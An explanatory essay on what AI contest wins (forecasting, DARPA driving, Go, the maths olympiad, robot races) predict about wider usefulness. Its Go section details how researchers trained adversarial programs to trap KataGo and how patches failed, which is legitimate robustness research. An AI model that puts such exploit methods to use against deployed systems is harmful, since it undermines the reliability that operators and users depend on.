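One prominent forecast that AI would not surpass people is still unresolved. Astral Codex Ten quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Bots have only matched people at forecasting, which does not refute the first prediction. The persuasion results of June 2026 count against the second, but they involved giving to charity, which is probably not the kind of act Kapoor and Narayanan meant.

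### Forecasting the next edition

The most useful number after a defeat is the margin divided by the rate of improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a gap of 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, and the best AI score had improved by 0.015 points over the previous year. (A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, so lower is better.) At that rate, closing the gap would take about 1.1 years. The institute forecast parity for November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, four months ahead of the central estimate, it announced that AI had likely reached parity.

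The same idea gives a program's chance of winning the next edition. Suppose a program trails the champion by 50 rating points and usually gains 80 points between editions, and luck and uncertainty about the trend typically shift the result by 60. It should then finish 30 points ahead, which is half the typical error, so it has about a 69% chance of winning. If it had trailed by 200 points, its chance would be about 2%. It would have lost last year in either case, so the loss alone doesn't show which chance is right.

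Even a trend based on several editions of a contest can mislead. A straight line through the first four Metaculus seasons slopes downwards and would have predicted a score of about −30 for the bots in early 2026, but they scored −1.25. Each season's score was too uncertain to support a line. The better trend to follow was the clear improvement on other tests of the AI models behind the bots. The narrow margin matters most for forecasting the next season. Even if neither side improves, the bots would finish ahead about three times in ten through luck, and a gain of two points would make them slight favourites.

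Spending helps show whether a trend will continue, provided that forecasters include spending on the technology that entrants build on. RoboCup offers no prize money, and university teams do most of the work, which is one reason to expect slower progress there than in programming contests. But Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the summer Metaculus Cup, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His bot could use language models that other companies had spent enormous sums to develop. Before that cup ended, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

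## Testing whether a win carries over to other work

A contest win alone is a poor guide to how soon the technology will be useful elsewhere. In mathematics, a famous open problem was solved about 14 months after AI's first olympiad gold medals. In driving, a public taxi service with nobody at the wheel came 15 years after the 2005 desert race. Go programs stronger than any champion had a weakness that an amateur could exploit, and humanoid robots that outrun people still load parts at less than half a worker's speed.

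### From the desert to driverless taxis

After five vehicles finished the desert race, DARPA set a harder task. In the Urban Challenge, held on 3 November 2007 on a former air base in California, vehicles had to merge, park, pass stopped cars and take turns at junctions among about 50 human-driven cars. Eleven teams qualified. Six vehicles finished the 85 km course, three of them without human intervention, as Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) report in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*. Their car, Boss, won in 4 hours and 10 minutes.

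The Urban Challenge was much closer to ordinary driving than the desert race had been, but Urmson and colleagues note that it still left out pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic. DARPA also gave every team a digital map of the lanes and stop signs, and generally limited speeds to 30 mph. The runner-up, Stanford's Junior, could not handle traffic lights, and its builders had never tested it among cyclists or pedestrians (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008, *Junior*). DARPA paused the robots whenever a jam formed, so the contest did not test how Junior would cope with a lasting one. Junior spent 78 minutes on pause, about 26 of them because other robots were stuck.

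The contest was also far too short to include rare events. The eleven cars could have driven about 580 miles in total. Even if none had failed, the usual 95% confidence level would have supported only the conclusion that failures happened less than once every 190 miles or so. Montemerlo and colleagues note that road accidents were killing more than 40,000 people a year in the United States. Americans drove roughly 3 trillion miles a year at the time, so human drivers had about one fatal accident for every 70 or 80 million miles.

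Boss was nowhere near that standard. Its builders counted three occasions in the final when it might have asked a person for help, or about one every 18 miles. It twice made an unnecessary U-turn, and in qualifying it mistook its own dust cloud for an obstacle. The team had tested it on more than 250 kinds of driving situation, but Urmson and colleagues warn that such a list makes it too easy to "teach to the test". Junior had a similar problem. It had been too cautious about merging in qualifying, so its team reduced the gap it required. In the final, where some traffic was faster, it turned left with an uncomfortably small gap in front of a robot doing 20 mph.

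MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reported a consensus at the event that the technology would reach farming and mining vehicles within a few years, but that fully autonomous consumer cars were probably at least a decade away. Sebastian Thrun of Stanford and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon both later led the Google project that became the taxi company Waymo. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

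Waymo grew slowly at first and then quickly. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company served 14 cities by September. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, but that nearly half of the miles it now drives are without a passenger.

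These taxis still work only inside set areas, which Waymo is gradually enlarging. In one expansion, it added nearly 250 square miles across five cities (Lambert, 2026). The service is also small next to ordinary ride-hailing. Uber handles more than a million passenger trips an hour, so it matches Waymo's weekly total from March in under half an hour. Rare or awkward situations also still cause trouble. Liberal.gr reports that US safety agencies were investigating how the taxis behaved around school buses, and that police or firefighters in San Francisco sometimes had to move taxis that got stuck.

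### How an amateur could beat a superhuman Go program

Driving on public roads is a different task from racing across a desert, so some loss of performance is unsurprising. But Go programs could fail badly even though the board and rules stayed the same.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat it. This attacker played KataGo repeatedly, while KataGo did not change. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Whenever the attacker won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version of KataGo to play.

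The researchers' first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. A simple rule about passing stopped this, so they trained another attacker against the repaired program. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before losing the stones.

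This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best human players. Searching longer helped KataGo somewhat, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacker. An Elo rating can't describe this, because a single number works only if players who beat strong opponents also tend to beat weak ones. A 97% win rate against KataGo implies that the attacker is about 600 points stronger than KataGo, which is stronger than any person, but the attacker is also weaker than most amateurs.

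KataGo learned by playing against itself, and the fatal kind of ring seldom arises when neither side is aiming for it. Misjudging the ring therefore hurt KataGo's results very little in training, and it barely lowered KataGo's rating, since ordinary opponents didn't create such positions either. A rating is an average that counts each weakness in proportion to how often opponents happen to run into it, but an opponent who knows about the weakness can steer toward it in every game.

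People can do this too. Kellin Pelrine, the researcher and amateur player who beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. He even beat one KataGo program on a public server after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone.

A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo is in normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Many experts had thought that one win would be a good result for him. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin said beforehand that nobody could currently beat AI in an even game. Yet an amateur using the right trick could give an earlier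 version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still beat it.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. Within months the original attacker could hardly win. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it was soon winning again, taking 47% of games with a variation of the same trap.

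Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

- Practice from trap positions, which KataGo's developers had continued. A new attacker won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched about a thousand times as much as it needs to be superhuman. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in the network of December 2023, which gave away two stones for no good reason.
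- Nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. The final version rarely lost to attackers it had met. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, beat it 81% of the time at a moderate search setting.
- A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in place of KataGo's usual design. The ring trap beat this one as well.

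The researchers think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. Their results also show that KataGo learned narrowly. It had to learn almost every new trap separately, even though the traps look to a person like minor variations on the old one and even a novice can learn to avoid them all from a short explanation.

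These attacks took a lot of computing power to find, and the later ones took more than the first, so the repairs helped somewhat. The tests stop in 2024, and KataGo may have improved since. But the weakness had gone unnoticed for years while professionals used the program every day, which is a reason to be wary of inferring reliability from a long winning record.

### From olympiad gold to open problems

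In July 2025, when two companies' systems reached gold level at the mathematics olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt warned against reading too much into it. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, he pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He listed likely obstacles for AI, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and lack of training data. It seemed obvious to him that the result did not show that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, but he said some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear.

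They disappeared faster than most people expected. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof passed the proof-checking program Lean a day later. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, made with AI, followed in November, 16 months after Litt's warning.

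Litt was right that nobody could have inferred this from the medal, and Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion at the time. The better clue was how OpenAI had won. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI said its system used only general-purpose techniques and was not built for the olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says that the time models could usefully spend reasoning had grown within a year from six seconds to around 100 minutes. Sequoia hoped that thousands or hundreds of thousands of hours would be enough for the greatest unsolved problems.

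That turned out to be about right. OpenAI put roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which is 880,000 hours of agent time, or a century of continuous work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 100 agents had first spent some 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. It also reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, and that another model took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

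A forecaster who looked only at the medal would have missed this growth in reasoning time. Projecting the growth forward another year would have left them much less surprised, although extra time was not guaranteed to keep producing better mathematics.

Research also resembles the olympiad in a way that helps machines, because in both somebody states a precise question and a valid proof settles it. Litt's worry about unclear rewards matters less for proofs, when a program like Lean can check every step, than for other parts of a mathematician's job, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. People still helped choose the question here. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two researchers, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had solved a related problem. The credit is still in dispute.

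The famous successes don't show how often such attempts fail. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, that the agents produced across all the problems they tried. OpenAI could tolerate many failures, since a failed proof uses up only computing time.

### Running fast and loading parts

The robot that won the 2026 Beijing half-marathon was faster than the human record holder, but in factory work humanoid robots are slower than people. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, they take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part into a machine, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. UBTech, a leading robot maker in Shenzhen, says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and the company aims to reach 80% by 2027, according to Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast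 as humans*.

A race depends mostly on legs, joints, cooling and batteries. Factory work needs some of these too, but it also needs hands, which the builders of the fastest sprinting robots had left off. When the robots first arrived at the bearing factory, they could not hold parts steadily, and engineers needed about 15,000 practice grasps to correct this. Success rates above 95% were possible in the laboratory, but oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past caused problems on the production line.

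The robots now succeed more than 98% of the time. At their current speed, a 2% failure rate would mean about two failed attempts an hour. At a person's speed, the same rate would mean almost five, and somebody would have to deal with each one. To replace a worker completely, the robots have to become both faster and more reliable.

The longest trial in a car factory had a similarly narrow task. Over 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure 02 robot loaded 90,000 metal parts in more than 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that the robot did the same operation the whole time, and that humanoid robots slow down or stop when a part or its position changes. The trial is good evidence of endurance, but BMW did not publish a worker's time for comparison.

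A newer model, Figure 03, arrived at the plant in June 2026 to do a harder job. It takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them on trolleys in the right order, as Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) describes. Doing this reliably would be much better evidence of useful ability than another record on the road. Most humanoid robots in car factories are still on trial.

City News Service expects Chinese shipments to rise from about 18,000 robots in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. But sales are weak evidence that the robots work as well as people, because factories may buy a slow robot for other reasons, such as a shortage of workers or a production line that changes too often for a fixed robotic arm.

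### Chollet's argument and the reply

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task does not measure general ability, because a developer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system enormous amounts of practice. With enough of either, even a system that learns very inefficiently can become a champion.

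Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Measuring it requires accounting for the system's prior knowledge, how much it practiced, how wide a range of tasks it can learn and how much they differ from what it has already seen. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, for example, needed 45,000 years of play to master 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Professionals play the same game after a few years of practice, so by Chollet's definition they are far more intelligent, even though they lost to it.

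To test for this, Chollet designed puzzles called ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. They are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. But developers beat the first version by using large amounts of computing power, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), so ARC scores also depend to some extent on resources. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which supports Chollet's view that a score alone leaves out something important.

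His definition has critics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that it covers everything people mean by the word.

Recent contest winners were general models, like the one OpenAI used in both the mathematics and informatics olympiads of 2025. A win is better evidence of broad ability when the developer has not tailored the model to that contest.

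Go fits Chollet's argument best. KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, yet it had great difficulty learning to avoid a trap that people can learn to avoid in minutes. The desert vehicles and the running robots also fit, because their builders designed them around one task and had to redo much of the work for the next.

Mathematics supports the reply, because general methods carried over from school problems to research in little more than a year. Chollet could answer that a general model has practiced almost everything, so its many skills come from that practice. That may be true, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the system will be useful. His argument still helps predict failures on unfamiliar tasks, such as GPT-5.4's low score when MathArena asked it to prove false theorems.

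The four cases can't show how much the general training mattered. Mathematics was the only one with a general model, but it was also the only one where mistakes did little harm and a computer could check the answer. A specialised system might also have done well under those conditions, and a general model might have struggled with driving.

### Predicting carry-over

| | Training | Cost of an error outside the contest | How far conditions vary outside it | What followed |
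|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert driving, 2005 | One task | Possibly a death | Enormously | Public driverless taxis after 15 years, still in set areas |
| Go, 2016–2017 | One game | A lost game | Little, unless an opponent looks for odd positions | A valuable training partner with a serious weakness |
| Mathematics olympiad, 2025 | Broad | Wasted computing time | Little, since a proof is still a proof | Famous open problems solved after 14 months |
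| Robot half-marathon, 2026 | One task | A stopped production line or an injury | A good deal | Factory trials, often at less than half a worker's speed |

Readers can better judge how narrow the training was by asking whether the developer prepared the system for that contest and whether the same system has done well at anything else. A company's statement that its model is general is useful evidence, but a good result on a task that outsiders chose is stronger evidence.

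The harm done by errors determines whether a system should be judged by its best attempt or its worst. A system that solves a problem in one try out of 100 has a 99% chance of solving it within 500 independent tries, and if a computer can recognise the correct answer, the wrong ones do no harm. But a taxi service can't discard its failures. If one ride in 100 ended in a crash, 500,000 rides a week would produce 5,000 crashes. A success rate that is good enough for one job can be far too low for another, so it is important to find out whether anyone can check the system's work before it takes effect.

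Variation is the easiest of the three to test, because an organiser can change one condition and run the system again. A different part, a false theorem or an opponent who plays strangely will often expose a weakness that repeating the same tests would miss. If performance hardly changes, the win probably applies more widely, but if it drops sharply, the system may be useful only where somebody can keep the conditions fixed, as BMW did and as Waymo partly does by limiting where its taxis go.

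By these standards, OpenAI's 2026 AtCoder win should carry over quite well to jobs such as scheduling deliveries or arranging a warehouse, where a program can score each plan before anyone uses it. It is weaker evidence about building software for a customer who can't yet say exactly what the program should do, because AtCoder gives every entrant a complete description of the problem.
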